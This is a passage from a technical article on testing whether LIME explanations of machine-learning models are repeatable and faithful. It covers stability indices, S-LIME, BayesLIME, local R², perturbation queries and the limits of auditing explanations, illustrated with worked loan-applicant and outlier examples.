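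If a retrained version replaces the model, a faithful explanation has to describe the new version. How much the variation between versions matters depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant who wants to know why a bank refused a loan needs an explanation of the model that made the decision, not of another version. Someone checking whether a training method produces models that rely on a spurious feature needs to know whether the finding still holds after retraining. In the invented example, the average coefficient for the outlying applicant's income is zero for model C and 0.60 for model B, so neither result supports a general conclusion about the training method.

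Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose withholding the explanation wherever epistemic uncertainty is high and telling the user that the model lacks data there. They argue that such an explanation describes the model in a region where the model itself may not be relevant. They tested the idea with SHAP, not LIME. The warning is useful, but withholding the explanation makes the model harder to audit. The bank may still act on the prediction, and the auditor would lose one of the rare cases that can expose a spurious feature.

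## How can one check that an explanation would come out the same again?

The simplest check is to run LIME again with a new seed and compare the results. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, argue that explanations should ideally depend very little on the sample, but they found no guidance on how many sampled points this would take.

The terms for these checks vary between papers. Sokol and Flach call an explainer "stable" if the same input always gets the same explanation, and "consistent" if similar inputs get similar explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, use the two words the other way round. It therefore helps to check whether a reported score compares explanations of the same input or of similar inputs.

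### Repeated runs with new seeds

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two indices that run from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) compares which features LIME selected in different runs. For each pair of runs, it divides the number of features that both selected by the number of features per explanation, and it averages the result over all pairs. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the sizes of the coefficients. It puts a 95% confidence interval, b ± 1.96·√Var(b), around each coefficient b. For each feature, it calculates the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, and it averages these shares over the features.

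For example, four runs on the same loan applicant might each select three features, with intervals that extend 0.10 on either side of each coefficient:

| | Income | Debt | Age | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.35 | −0.20 | 0.05 | not selected |
| Run 2 | 0.12 | −0.15 | not selected | 0.06 |
| Run 3 | 0.43 | −0.25 | 0.08 | not selected |
| Run 4 | 0.20 | not selected | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Runs 1 and 3 share all three features, and the other five pairs share two, so the VSI is (1 + 5 × 2/3) / 6 = 0.72, or 72. The intervals for income overlap in three of the six pairs, and those for each of the other features overlap in every pair. The CSI is therefore (50 + 100 + 100 + 100) / 4, or about 88, even though the coefficient for income, which is the largest in three of the four runs, often differs between runs.

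Visani and colleagues tried the indices on a credit risk model, with ten runs and seven features per explanation. Both indices were high for one customer under suitable settings, but a poor choice of kernel width and ridge penalty made LIME unstable. They caution that agreement between runs does not show that an explanation is close to the model. The VSI is still in use, and Yaacov and colleagues reported it as the stability score for their process data.

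The VSI can be high for trivial reasons. If a table has ten features or fewer, LIME's default explanation includes all of them, so the VSI is 100 whatever the coefficients are. Even choosing ten of twelve features at random would give an average VSI of 83.

The CSI can be high even when the coefficients vary a lot, because noisier coefficients get wider intervals. If the intervals have the right width, about 99.4% of pairs overlap however noisy the coefficients are. In *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*, Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023) measured a CSI of 99.39, almost exactly this figure, with LIME's default distance and kernel width.

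The CSI falls when the intervals are too narrow, which happens when the weights are very uneven. The variance formula treats outputs at low-weight points as noisier, although f has no noise. As a result, the intervals are roughly as wide as they would be for n equally weighted points, but their width should depend on the effective sample size. When Barrera-Vicent and colleagues switched to Manhattan distance and kept the old kernel width, the CSI dropped to 9.48. Manhattan distance here counts the bins that differ, and with 30 features and the old width, a typical sampled point has a weight of about 0.0000003. The CSI returned to 99.35 after they rescaled the width.

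This flaw makes the CSI useful for some outliers. For example, if LIME samples around the mean of two features and the instance is 5 standard deviations from that mean, 5,000 sampled points have an effective sample size of about 90. The intervals are then about seven times too narrow, and only around 30% of pairs of intervals would overlap.

#### Comparing rankings

Another approach is to compare how the runs rank the features. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, use the average rank correlation over R runs:

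consistency = 2 / (R(R − 1)) · Σ ρ(a, b).

The sum is over all pairs of runs a and b, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The experiments used LIME to explain a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices, budgets and forms, and varied how LIME divides the page into patches.

| How LIME divides the page | Average rank correlation |
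|---|---|
| Quickshift (groups similar pixels) | 0.43 |
| SLIC (compact groups of similar pixels) | 0.79 |
| Boxes around the text | 0.93 |
| Plain grid of 4 × 4 | 0.98 |

More sampled points improved the agreement, but divisions with many patches needed far more of them. Some of the difference may come from the measure, which gives changes at the bottom of the ranking as much weight as changes at the top. Suppose a model has 30 features, of which the same three always come first in the same order, while the other 27 have tiny coefficients in random order. The expected correlation between two runs is only 0.27, even though the three most important features are ranked identically in both.

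Lindl and colleagues used a closely related measure, Kendall's W, for photographs. For R runs without ties, the average rank correlation equals (R·W − 1) / (R − 1), so their W of 0.889 for LIME over ten runs corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.88. They ranked only the ten most important patches, which avoids most of the noise at the bottom of the ranking.

Fairly repeatable explanations can still miss a shortcut. Many documents in the collection carry an identification code that reveals their type. Explanations based on text boxes ranked this code first in 15 of 60 sampled documents. For those 15, explanations based on SLIC patches ranked it in the top five only five times, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues suggest that SLIC merges the small code with its surroundings.

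#### How many runs?

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability score for LIME changed little with the number of runs, apart from a mild deviation on one dataset at only five runs. This supports using a modest number of runs. But the average score can stabilize before a rare failure appears. If one run in twenty gives a badly wrong explanation, there is a 60% chance that none of ten runs will show the problem.

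More runs do not help if LIME makes the same mistake every time. For example, a model that adds two features has a slope of 1 for each. If LIME again uses mean-centred sampling to explain an instance 10 standard deviations from the mean, the ridge penalty pushes both coefficients below 0.0001 in practically every run.

### Choosing the number of points with a test

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen patient from a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features. Each run sampled 1,000 points and selected five features. Only three features were selected in every run.

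Part of the instability comes from the Lasso, which LIME can use to select features. Zhou and colleagues also tested the Lasso on an exactly linear function with slopes of 1, 0.75 and 0.7. With 1,000 points, it picked the feature with slope 0.7 before the one with slope 0.75 in about 20% of runs, although the data contained no noise.

Their method, S-LIME, adds features one at a time and tests each choice. At each step, it looks at the part of f's output that the features chosen so far leave unexplained, and calculates how strongly each remaining feature is associated with it. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be the two strongest associations. S-LIME accepts the leading feature if

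ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > z_α · √(2V/n),

where n is the number of sampled points, V is the estimated variance of a single point's contribution to the difference, and z_α is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The factor 2 is there because the current sample and a hypothetical repeat both have sampling error. If the test succeeds, a new sample would probably put the same feature first.

If the test fails, S-LIME estimates how many points it needs. The new number is n · (z_α / z)², where z is the observed difference divided by √(2V/n). For example, with n = 1,000, V = 0.5 and a difference of 0.025, z is 0.79, so S-LIME would start again with about 4,330 points. If two features are equally important, no sample would separate them, so a maximum set by the user stops the process. At the maximum, S-LIME runs the whole selection once more without testing its choices.

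Zhou and colleagues measured the results with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. It is stricter than the VSI; the four loan runs in the earlier table score 0.58 instead of 0.72. For the top five features, averaged over 50 randomly chosen patients, S-LIME raised the index from 0.80 to 0.84 on the breast-cancer data and from 0.34 to 0.99 on hospital records with 600 columns. S-LIME could use up to 10,000 points on the first dataset and 100,000 on the second, while the comparison runs of LIME used 1,000, a fifth of the default for tabular data.

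S-LIME tests the order in which LIME selects features, not the size of their coefficients. The test relies on the central limit theorem, which needs many points with appreciable weight. With mean-centred sampling and two features, an instance 7 standard deviations from the mean would need about two million sampled points for an effective sample size of 1,000. S-LIME would therefore probably reach its maximum number of samples or base its test on very few points with appreciable weight.

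A method can also get a perfect score just because it involves no chance. *ITL-LIME* (2025) compares several variants of LIME. Its own method and the older D-LIME both use real instances instead of random samples, and both reach a Jaccard index of 100%. Visani and colleagues warn that D-LIME may approximate the model badly in regions with few training points.

### Intervals from a single run

BayesLIME, the method of Slack and colleagues, estimates the uncertainty of each coefficient without repeated runs. It assumes that the model's output at a sampled point z is a linear function of the features plus an error:

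f(z) = φ·z + ε, where ε has mean 0 and variance σ²/π(z).

Here φ is the list of coefficients and π(z) the point's weight, so the surrogate may be further off at points with small weights. Before seeing any outputs, BayesLIME assumes that each coefficient is normally distributed around zero with variance σ². The sampled outputs then update this assumption to a posterior distribution, which is again normal for a given σ²:

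- its mean is φ̂ = VZᵀΠY
- its covariance is σ²V, where V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹.

The rows of Z are the sampled points, Π holds their weights, Y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The mean equals LIME's coefficients with a ridge penalty of 1. BayesLIME estimates σ² from the weighted squared errors of the surrogate and reports an interval that should contain the coefficient with 95% probability.

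Slack and colleagues tested these intervals by calculating them from 100 sampled points and checking whether they contained the coefficients estimated from 10,000 points. They did in 95.5% of cases on COMPAS, 96.9% on German credit data and 91.4% to 97.2% on images. This shows that the intervals predict what LIME would return with more points, but not that they contain the model's actual local slope.

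BayesLIME can also predict how many more points it needs. After S initial points, the estimate is

G = 4s² / (π̄ · (W / z)²) − S,

where s² is the average weighted squared error, π̄ the average weight, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in their derivation it is the distance from the centre to either end. If S = 200, s² = 0.03 and π̄ = 0.6, an interval of ±0.05 needs about 107 more points, and one of ±0.02 about 1,720. In their experiments with handwritten digits, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000 points, depending on the image and the precision requested.

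The 4 in the formula applies when each feature is switched on in half the sampled points. With quartile bins, only a quarter of sampled points share the instance's bin, which raises the total by about a third. For a category that appears in one row in a thousand, the total is about 250 times as large.

The intervals can be badly wrong for a distant outlier. Take the sum of two features again, with an instance 7 standard deviations from the mean in one feature and average in the other. With mean-centred sampling, 5,000 points and the instance's own row, the expected weights give these intervals:

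| | True slope | BayesLIME's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme feature | 1 | 0.25 to 0.28 |
| Average feature | 1 | 0.00 to 0.03 |

The weights are so small that the surrogate's errors add little to the estimate of σ². BayesLIME therefore estimates a very small σ² and gives narrow intervals for coefficients that the penalty has shrunk. Doubling the number of points would move the first coefficient from 0.27 to 0.41, well outside its interval. Checking the total weight of the sampled points would reveal the problem.

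### Nearby inputs

New seeds cannot show whether a nearly identical instance would get a similar explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this with a local Lipschitz estimate:

L(ξ) = max ‖b(ξ) − b(x)‖ / ‖ξ − x‖, over all x within a distance ε of ξ.

b(x) is the list of coefficients in the explanation of x, and the double bars denote length. The estimate is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. They set ε to 0.1 and searched for the worst neighbour with a budget of 40 explanations for LIME. For images of handwritten digits, small amounts of noise barely changed the predicted probability but sometimes changed LIME's explanation dramatically.

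They offer a second version that compares only real instances from the test set. They used it for COMPAS, where the features are categories and tiny changes make little sense. An outlier in continuous data, however, usually has no real neighbours to compare. With two independent, normally distributed features and 600 test points, the expected number of neighbours within 0.1 standard deviations is about three for an instance at the mean and 0.00001 for one 5 standard deviations away. Checking an outlier therefore requires invented neighbours, which should be plausible, since changing correlated features independently could create impossible cases.

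*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) does this by adding realistic noise to business data. It found that LIME's explanations were most stable for random forests and least stable for LightGBM, a type of gradient boosting. On German credit data, the stability scores were 0.79 for random forests and 0.64 for LightGBM.

Sampling noise can inflate the Lipschitz estimate. If a coefficient varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, two explanations of the same instance typically differ by about 0.03. For two instances 0.01 apart, a difference of that size gives a ratio of about 3, even if their explanations would agree with unlimited sampled points. Using the same seed for both instances, or averaging many runs for each, reduces this effect.

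With the default bins, the estimate can be misleadingly high or low. In the earlier example of a linear model with slope s, LIME's coefficient jumps from −3.3s to +3.3s at the median, so two ordinary instances 0.01 apart on either side of it give a ratio of about 670s, although the slope never changes. An outlier at 50 shares its bin with all its neighbours, so with the same seed their explanations are almost identical and the estimate is close to zero.

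A low estimate may also reflect broad sampling. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, for a version of LIME that samples around the instance, L is at most the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the sampling. Doubling σ halves this bound but makes the explanation less local. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) also connects stable explanations to how smooth the model is near the instance, so a high estimate may correctly reflect an erratic model.

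### Changed settings

An explanation can also depend on settings other than the random seed. Changing these one at a time while keeping the same model shows whether it does, whereas the retraining test changes the model itself.

Kernel width is the most obvious setting to vary, because it can reverse the sign of a coefficient. In *OptiLIME* (2020), Visani, Bagli and Chesani show on a small artificial dataset that wider kernels raise the CSI and lower R². They also find that the ridge penalty distorts the coefficients when the kernel is narrow, and recommend removing it. Their method lets the user choose a minimum R², such as 0.9, and searches for the widest kernel that reaches it.

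This is a sensible compromise for ordinary instances. But when sampling is centred on the mean, most of the points sampled to explain an outlier are ordinary cases. If the model is nearly linear among those cases, a very wide kernel can reach the target and still produce an explanation that gives little information about the outlier.

Changing the bins can expose errors that new seeds cannot. In the earlier example, the instance is at 78 and the output drops to 0.1 between 75 and 80. Quartile bins give a coefficient of +0.31 in nearly every run. With deciles, the instance falls in the bin from 70 to 80, and the coefficient becomes −0.29.

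For an outlier, more bins may make little difference, because it remains in the outermost one. Changing the kind of sampling is more revealing. Take again the model whose output is 0 up to the mean of a feature, rises to 1 over the next 3 standard deviations and then stays flat. The model also has a second feature, which it ignores. For an instance at 5 standard deviations, where the true slope is zero, LIME gives:

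| Sampling | Coefficient of the first feature |
|---|---|
| Binned | About +0.4 (difference in output between bins) |
| Mean-centred | About +0.15 per standard deviation |
| Instance-centred | About +0.001 per standard deviation |

The binned coefficient has a different unit, so only its sign and ranking can be compared with those of the other coefficients. A feature that seems important under one kind of sampling and irrelevant under another is still worth examining further.

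The reference data matter most in sparse regions. In the firm with 100 apprentices and 100 employees close to retirement, a 40-year-old gets the same explanation as a 21-year-old. Adding one more apprentice to the reference data lowers the median age, which is a bin boundary, from 41 to 22, and the 40-year-old then gets the same explanation as a 61-year-old. Repeating LIME on resampled rows of the reference data would reveal this, as well as the effect of a single extreme value. Changing only the random seed would not, because the bin boundaries would stay the same.

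### An outlier that passes the checks

With the default bins, an explanation can pass the repeatability tests and still have the wrong sign for the outlier. Suppose the reference incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100, in thousands, and a model ignores debt and returns 0.3 for incomes below 75, 0.9 from 75 to 120, and 0.1 above 120. An applicant with an income of 150 gets 0.1, lower than anyone in the reference data.

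LIME puts this applicant in the top income bin, where it samples incomes from 75 to 100. The average output is 0.9 in that bin and 0.3 elsewhere, so the coefficient of income is within about 0.001 of +0.60 in every run. The VSI and CSI are close to 100. S-LIME readily selects income over debt, and BayesLIME reports an interval about 0.002 wide. The local Lipschitz estimate is also close to zero, because an applicant with an income of 149 or 151 gets the same explanation.

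Switching to instance-centred sampling changes the coefficient to about −0.16 per standard deviation, because lowering the income below 120 raises the output. The other checks miss this because they all use LIME's own sampled points, among which only the applicant's row has an income above 100.

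## How can one check that a repeatable explanation is true to the model?

For the applicant with an income of 150, LIME's income coefficient of +0.60 has the wrong sign in every run. Finding such an error requires information that LIME's sampled points do not contain. The easiest source to use is the model's output at the instance, which LIME has already recorded. Checks that use reference data or new queries to f take more work, and building other models whose workings are known takes the most.

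### Comparing outputs at the instance

When its `verbose` option is on, LIME prints the surrogate's output at the instance, which one can compare with the model's output. For the applicant with an income of 150, the surrogate returns 0.9 and the model returns 0.1, so the surrogate is off by 0.8.

Large gaps between the surrogate's output and the model's are not unusual. In *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2019) reran an example from LIME's online tutorial, in which a random forest classifies iris flowers. In about 20% of the explanations, the surrogate's output differed from the forest's probability by more than 0.4.

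Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) propose explanations that have to match the model at the instance. They describe inputs by yes-or-no features coded as +1 and −1, including a constant that serves as the intercept. An explanation is a list of coefficients w, of which at most k are non-zero, and it must satisfy the anchoring condition

w·ξ = f(ξ).

They judge an explanation by its relevance error,

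R(w) = E[¼(f(z) − f(ξ))² | w·z = w·ξ].

The relevance error measures how far the model's outputs differ from f(ξ), its output for the instance ξ, on random inputs that get the same surrogate output as ξ. For a classifier that returns −1 or +1, it is the probability that such an input gets the opposite class from ξ. Suppose an explanation attributes an approved loan to a high income and a low debt. If the model refuses 2% of random applicants who have both, the relevance error is 0.02.

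Minimising the relevance error directly is intractable for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error, F(w) = E[¼(f(z) − w·z)²]. Anchoring connects the two. If w·z = w·ξ and the explanation is anchored, then w·z = f(ξ), so both formulas contain the same squared difference. The relevance error is therefore an average over some of the inputs that the fidelity error covers, and it cannot exceed F(w) divided by the probability of drawing one of them. In their sampling scheme, each feature of z matches the instance with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), where σ sets how local the explanation is. Matching on all k features is enough to give the same surrogate output, so

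R(w) ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · F(w).

With k = 5 and σ = 1, the factor is 4.79. The bound does not hold for explanations that miss f(ξ).

One study compared LIME with two anchored methods of its own on neural networks for 16 tabular datasets, using ten random test instances from each. LIME's surrogate missed f(ξ) in all 160 cases, and the average gap for each dataset ranged from 0.026 to 0.783 on a scale from −1 to 1. LIME often had the lower fidelity error, because its surrogate did not have to match f(ξ), but its relevance error was higher on 15 datasets and tied on the other. Sampling more points did not help LIME. On all four datasets where the study varied the number of points, LIME had a higher relevance error with 100,000 points than the anchored methods had with 100.

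This comparison favours their methods, which they designed to reduce the relevance error. It is also weak evidence about outliers, because the networks took binned features as input and could not distinguish an income of 150 from one of 80 in the same bin.

Forcing the surrogate to match the model at the instance can improve or worsen the explanation. In the one-feature example with the instance at 78, it changes LIME's coefficient from +0.31 to −0.40, which has the right sign. But for the applicant with an income of 150, the surrogate's output must fall by 0.8 to match the model's. A least-squares fit with the default weights does this by lowering both coefficients by 0.48 and raising the intercept slightly, which leaves income at +0.12 and debt at −0.48. The explanation then agrees with f at the instance, but debt appears to be the most important feature even though the model ignores it.

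With mean-centred sampling, a close match at a distant outlier may only mean that the instance's own row has pulled the fit towards itself. Refitting the surrogate without that row shows whether this has happened. In the earlier example of a sum of two features, with the instance 7 standard deviations out, refitting lowers the surrogate's output from 6.93 to about 3.3.

### Local R²

LIME also reports a weighted R²:

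R² = 1 − Σᵢ πᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² / Σᵢ πᵢ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the weighted average of the model's outputs.

Both sums run over LIME's sampled points, so R² measures the fit wherever most of the weight lies. For the applicant with an income of 150, R² is about 0.997, because the surrogate fits the model almost perfectly at the sampled incomes below 100. The surrogate has a large error on only one of the 5,000 rows, the applicant's own.

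Mean-centred sampling can give the same false reassurance in tables with many features. Suppose a table has fifty independent, normally distributed features, and f returns the first feature's value, measured in standard deviations from the mean, up to 4, then falls by 1 for each further standard deviation. For an instance at 7, f returns 1 and has a slope of −1. LIME gives the feature a coefficient of about +0.95, with an R² of about 0.96, because nearly all its sampled points lie on the rising part.

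*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which explains models of energy systems, treats a high R² as evidence that LIME's coefficients represent the model's local behaviour. That inference is sound only if the weighted points are near the instance. According to the documentation of eli5, a software library that includes a version of LIME, a high score can also mean that the generated data are too uniform or that most of them have very low weights.

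A better measure compares the surrogate with the model at new points close to the instance. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 points within a fixed radius and calculates the root-mean-square difference between the two. In the fifty-feature example, points within half a standard deviation of the instance would give a difference of about 5.7. This measure also works where f is flat, whereas R² divides by a variance close to zero there and can be low or undefined even if the surrogate is accurate.

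A surrogate can fit the model much worse near the instance than overall, even when sampling is centred on the instance. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) fitted surrogates to a neural network at 50 points on its decision boundary, using two features. The mean squared error was 0.054 over all test points but 0.109 within 0.3 of the instance. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they hardly affected the overall figure. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) had already found that LIME fitted significantly worse at small radii than at large ones on similar data.

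#### Changes that R² does not reveal

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found that R² can stay almost constant while LIME's coefficients change. Patel trained a random forest on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then replaced each age in the forest's input with the midpoint of a bin, without retraining the forest. The six versions used three, five or ten bins, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people. LIME explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time, using 5,000 sampled points and five seeds, with its own binning switched off.

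Patel first measured the ordinary noise by comparing runs with different seeds on the original ages. The coefficient of age differed by a median of 0.0022 between these runs. With three bins of equal width, the new ages changed it by 0.0073, about three times as much. With three bins of equal counts, the change was only slightly larger than the noise, and in the other four versions it was no larger. The median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout.

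The study shows that an unchanged R² is no evidence of an unchanged explanation. This does not necessarily mean that R² missed an error, because binning the ages changes the function that LIME explains, so a correct coefficient might change too. The medians also hide some variation in R² between individuals, and a sample of 120 people may contain no outliers. The study's noise measurement is worth copying because it shows which differences a single pair of runs could produce by chance.

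Surrogates can match a model's outputs equally well and still differ on which feature matters most, so a close match does not establish which features the model uses. In another experiment on census data, Burger fitted LIME's surrogate to rows drawn from each person's 150 nearest neighbours, then shuffled the columns of those rows. The feature with the largest coefficient changed for 16% to 20% of the 250 people, compared with 8% when Burger drew the rows again without shuffling. The mean squared error on nearby held-out people stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066.

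### Data near the instance

The effective sample size shows whether a few points dominate the fit, and it takes almost no extra computation once LIME has calculated the weights. With mean-centred sampling and an instance 7 standard deviations out, it is clearly low for two features but not for ten, even though the weighted points are farther from the instance with ten. The distance between the instance and the weighted centre is therefore worth reporting too. With the default bins, the effective sample size stays high even when the instance is an outlier. For two features, it is about 4,580 out of 5,000 whichever instance LIME explains.

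Distance to the nearest reference points is more informative than distance from the mean, especially for gaps in the middle of the data. In the firm with apprentices and older employees, a 40-year-old is one year from the mean age but 18 years from the nearest colleague, while every other employee has 99 colleagues within four years. A check based on nearest neighbours would flag the 40-year-old, whom a check based on distance from the mean would miss.

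Burger turned this idea into a detector. It measures how far a point is from its 15 nearest reference rows and flags the point if that distance is greater than for 90% of held-out real rows. On six features of the census data, it flagged 10.1% of new real rows and 35.9% of LIME's sampled points. The detector could also be run on the instance being explained. For the sampled points, the share of total weight on flagged points would be more relevant than the number flagged.

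Checking against explicit rules can catch impossible values that a distance measure might miss. In the census data, capital gains and losses cannot be negative, and both are usually zero. Burger added normally distributed noise to five numerical features, and 73% of the resulting rows broke a physical rule, nearly always because a gain or loss had become negative. A rate of about 75% is expected, since two independent draws around zero are both non-negative only a quarter of the time. On a different set of six features, only 0.2% of LIME's sampled points broke such a rule, although the detector flagged 35.9% of the sampled points as unusual.

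The Interpretable Machine Learning lecture slides *Local Explanations* describe two other detectors. One is a classifier trained to distinguish real rows from randomly generated ones. It can detect odd combinations, such as a tiny flat with six bedrooms, but it may fail on extreme values. If the generated rows stay within the range of the data, an applicant with fifty times the median income lies outside both training groups, and the classifier has to extrapolate.

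The other detector uses DBSCAN, a clustering method. A reference row is a core point if at least m rows lie within a distance ε of it. Core points and their neighbours form clusters, and a new point outside every cluster counts as off-distribution. The detector would flag an extreme income, but the user has to choose m and ε without clear guidance, and distances become less informative when there are many features.

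A warning from any of these detectors means that the explanation depends on how f extrapolates, so further queries are needed. It does not show that the explanation is wrong. If f is linear, for example, instance-centred sampling gives nearly correct coefficients however far the instance is from the data.

### Changing a feature and querying the model

The most direct test is to change a feature that LIME ranks as important and see whether f responds as the surrogate predicts. In the example of the applicant with an income of 150, the model returns 0.3 for incomes below 75, 0.9 from 75 to 120, and 0.1 above 120, but the tester does not know this.

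With the default bins, LIME's coefficient of +0.60 predicts that the output will fall by 0.60 if the income leaves the top bin and will not change if it stays there. With instance-centred sampling, the coefficient is −0.16 per standard deviation. One standard deviation is about 29, so lowering the income by 40 should raise the output by 0.22.

| Change | Predicted with default bins | Predicted with instance-centred sampling | Actual change in f |
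|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 150 to 140 | 0 | +0.06 | 0 |
| Income from 150 to 110 | 0 | +0.22 | +0.80 |
| Income from 150 to 60 | −0.60 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Debt to another quarter | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the income to 60 shows that the default explanation has the wrong sign. Instance-centred sampling gets the direction right, but a straight line cannot describe a model that rises and then falls. The small change to 140 reveals neither problem, so trying changes of several sizes is important. Testing ten features with six changes each takes 60 queries, far fewer than the 5,000 that LIME uses.

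The test also works for the instance 7 standard deviations out, where the surrogate's output was close to the model's. According to LIME's coefficients, lowering one feature by one standard deviation should reduce the output by 0.27, and lowering the other should reduce it by 0.01. The actual reduction is 1 in both cases.

White and d'Avila Garcez built this kind of test into a method called CLEAR. For each feature, it moves away from the instance in small steps until the predicted class changes, then compares that point with the one calculated from the surrogate. In one example, a network gave a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes. According to the surrogate, the probability would reach 0.5 if glucose fell by 0.512 on a standardised scale. The network's probability actually reached 0.5 after a fall of 0.557, so the surrogate's error was 0.045.

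A surrogate's estimate counted as correct if this error was below 0.25. LIME's surrogates, with bins switched off and 15,000 sampled points, were correct in only 12% to 30% of cases, depending on the dataset. On the credit-card data, where they scored lowest, their adjusted R² still averaged about 0.7 and they gave the right class for over 94% of instances. CLEAR's surrogates were correct in 39% to 80% of cases, and in 55% to 99.8% when they were also fitted to the points where the class changed. The higher range is less impressive than it looks because those surrogates were tested on the same points they had been fitted to.

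This standard is demanding for a local explanation, because a surrogate can have the correct slope at the instance and still misplace a distant class boundary, and the boundary is often distant for an outlier. Smaller changes are a fairer test of the local slope, while larger ones test whether the explanation accounts for the whole prediction.

Changing one feature at a time can create unrealistic inputs, for example by lowering an applicant's income but not their spending. It can also miss features that substitute for each other, like "Posting" and "godless" in the earlier example. Testing every pair of features can reveal such substitutes, but with ten features it adds 45 queries for each size of change.

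### Models with known features

The tests so far examine one explanation of one model. To test LIME itself, one can run it on a model when it is already known which features the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with planted features in 2016, but they averaged their results over many reviews, so we can learn little about outliers from them.

Randomly chosen test instances would rarely include outliers. If a table has two independent, normally distributed features, the chance that any of 1,000 random instances lies 5 or more standard deviations from the mean is about 0.4%. A test therefore has to place some instances in sparse regions deliberately and report their results separately. If outliers make up 1% of the instances and all their explanations are wrong, LIME could still score 99% overall.

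One can test the method on a model written by hand, such as the sum of two features, for which the correct explanation is known everywhere. However, a formula this simple may behave quite unlike the model the user wants to explain.

Alternatively, one can train a model of the same type on labels that depend only on chosen features. This is more realistic, but the trained model may also use other features, as the earlier credit-score forest did when income and spending disagreed. In sparse regions of the training data, where the test matters most, it is least certain that the model uses only the chosen features.

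A third option is to add a known effect to the actual model's outputs. For the applicant with an income of 150, one could add 0.5 to every output for an income above 120 and run LIME again with the same seed. With the default bins, the income coefficient rises by only about 0.0005, because no sampled point except the applicant's own row is above 120. With instance-centred sampling, it rises by about 0.10 per standard deviation. LIME with its default settings would therefore miss any effect confined to incomes above the range of the data.

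This test needs no new queries to f. If the sampled points and the features in the surrogate stay the same, LIME's coefficients for the modified model are its coefficients for f plus its coefficients for the planted effect. The result therefore does not depend on f, so the test shows whether LIME could detect an effect near the instance, but not whether f has one.

### Auditing explanations without access to the model

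Most of these checks require access to f. Someone refused a loan usually has only the decision and an explanation from the bank, which may have an interest in making its model look fair. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether many such people could check the explanations by pooling their decisions and explanations.

In their setting, an auditor gets n instances drawn at random from the data distribution, with the model's class and the explanation for each. The auditor cannot choose further inputs. An explanation of an instance x consists of a region Rₓ around it and a simple classifier gₓ that is supposed to match f in that region. Its local loss is the probability that the two disagree on a random data point in the region:

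L(x) = Pr[gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ Rₓ].

The auditor chooses a threshold γ, such as 0.2, and wants to estimate the share of instances whose local loss is at least γ. Even a share of zero would meet only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can match the model f locally and still mislead in other ways.

The difficulty depends on the locality λ, which is the probability that a random data point falls in the region, taken for the instance where this probability is smallest. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditor there are a classifier and an explainer that defeat it if

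n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where ε is the larger of the two error tolerances, one for γ and one for the estimated share, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. With this little data, the auditor's estimate falls outside the tolerances with a probability of at least one third. For small tolerances, the number of instances needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

An auditor can judge an explanation only from data points inside its region, and small regions rarely contain any besides the instance being explained. Combining weak evidence from many regions does not solve this in general, because the proof constructs cases in which seeing fewer than roughly 1/ε points in a region gives no information about whether the explanation there is good.

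Large regions make auditing feasible. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that needs about 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) instances, ignoring constants and logarithms, where ε₁ is the tolerance for γ and ε₂ is the tolerance for the share. With λ = 0.05, γ = 0.2, ε₁ = 0.2 and ε₂ = 0.05, the method needs about 13,000 instances, on the same basis.

In high dimensions, however, accurate regions may have to be tiny. A region that covers half the data on each of 30 independent features contains only about one data point in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a similar result for data on three concentric spheres, where the middle sphere is one class and the inner and outer spheres are the other. If a linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere uses a ball as its region, either it disagrees with f on at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d)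 of all the data, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 30, that is about one data point in 70 trillion. With tolerances of 0.01, the constants in their proof imply that about two billion instances would not be enough to audit every explainer with regions that small.

They conclude that users who see only decisions and explanations cannot verify the explanations in such settings, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. This result applies to the worst case, and a particular explainer may be easier to audit. LIME also does not state the region in which its surrogate should hold, so an auditor would first have to get the provider to specify one.

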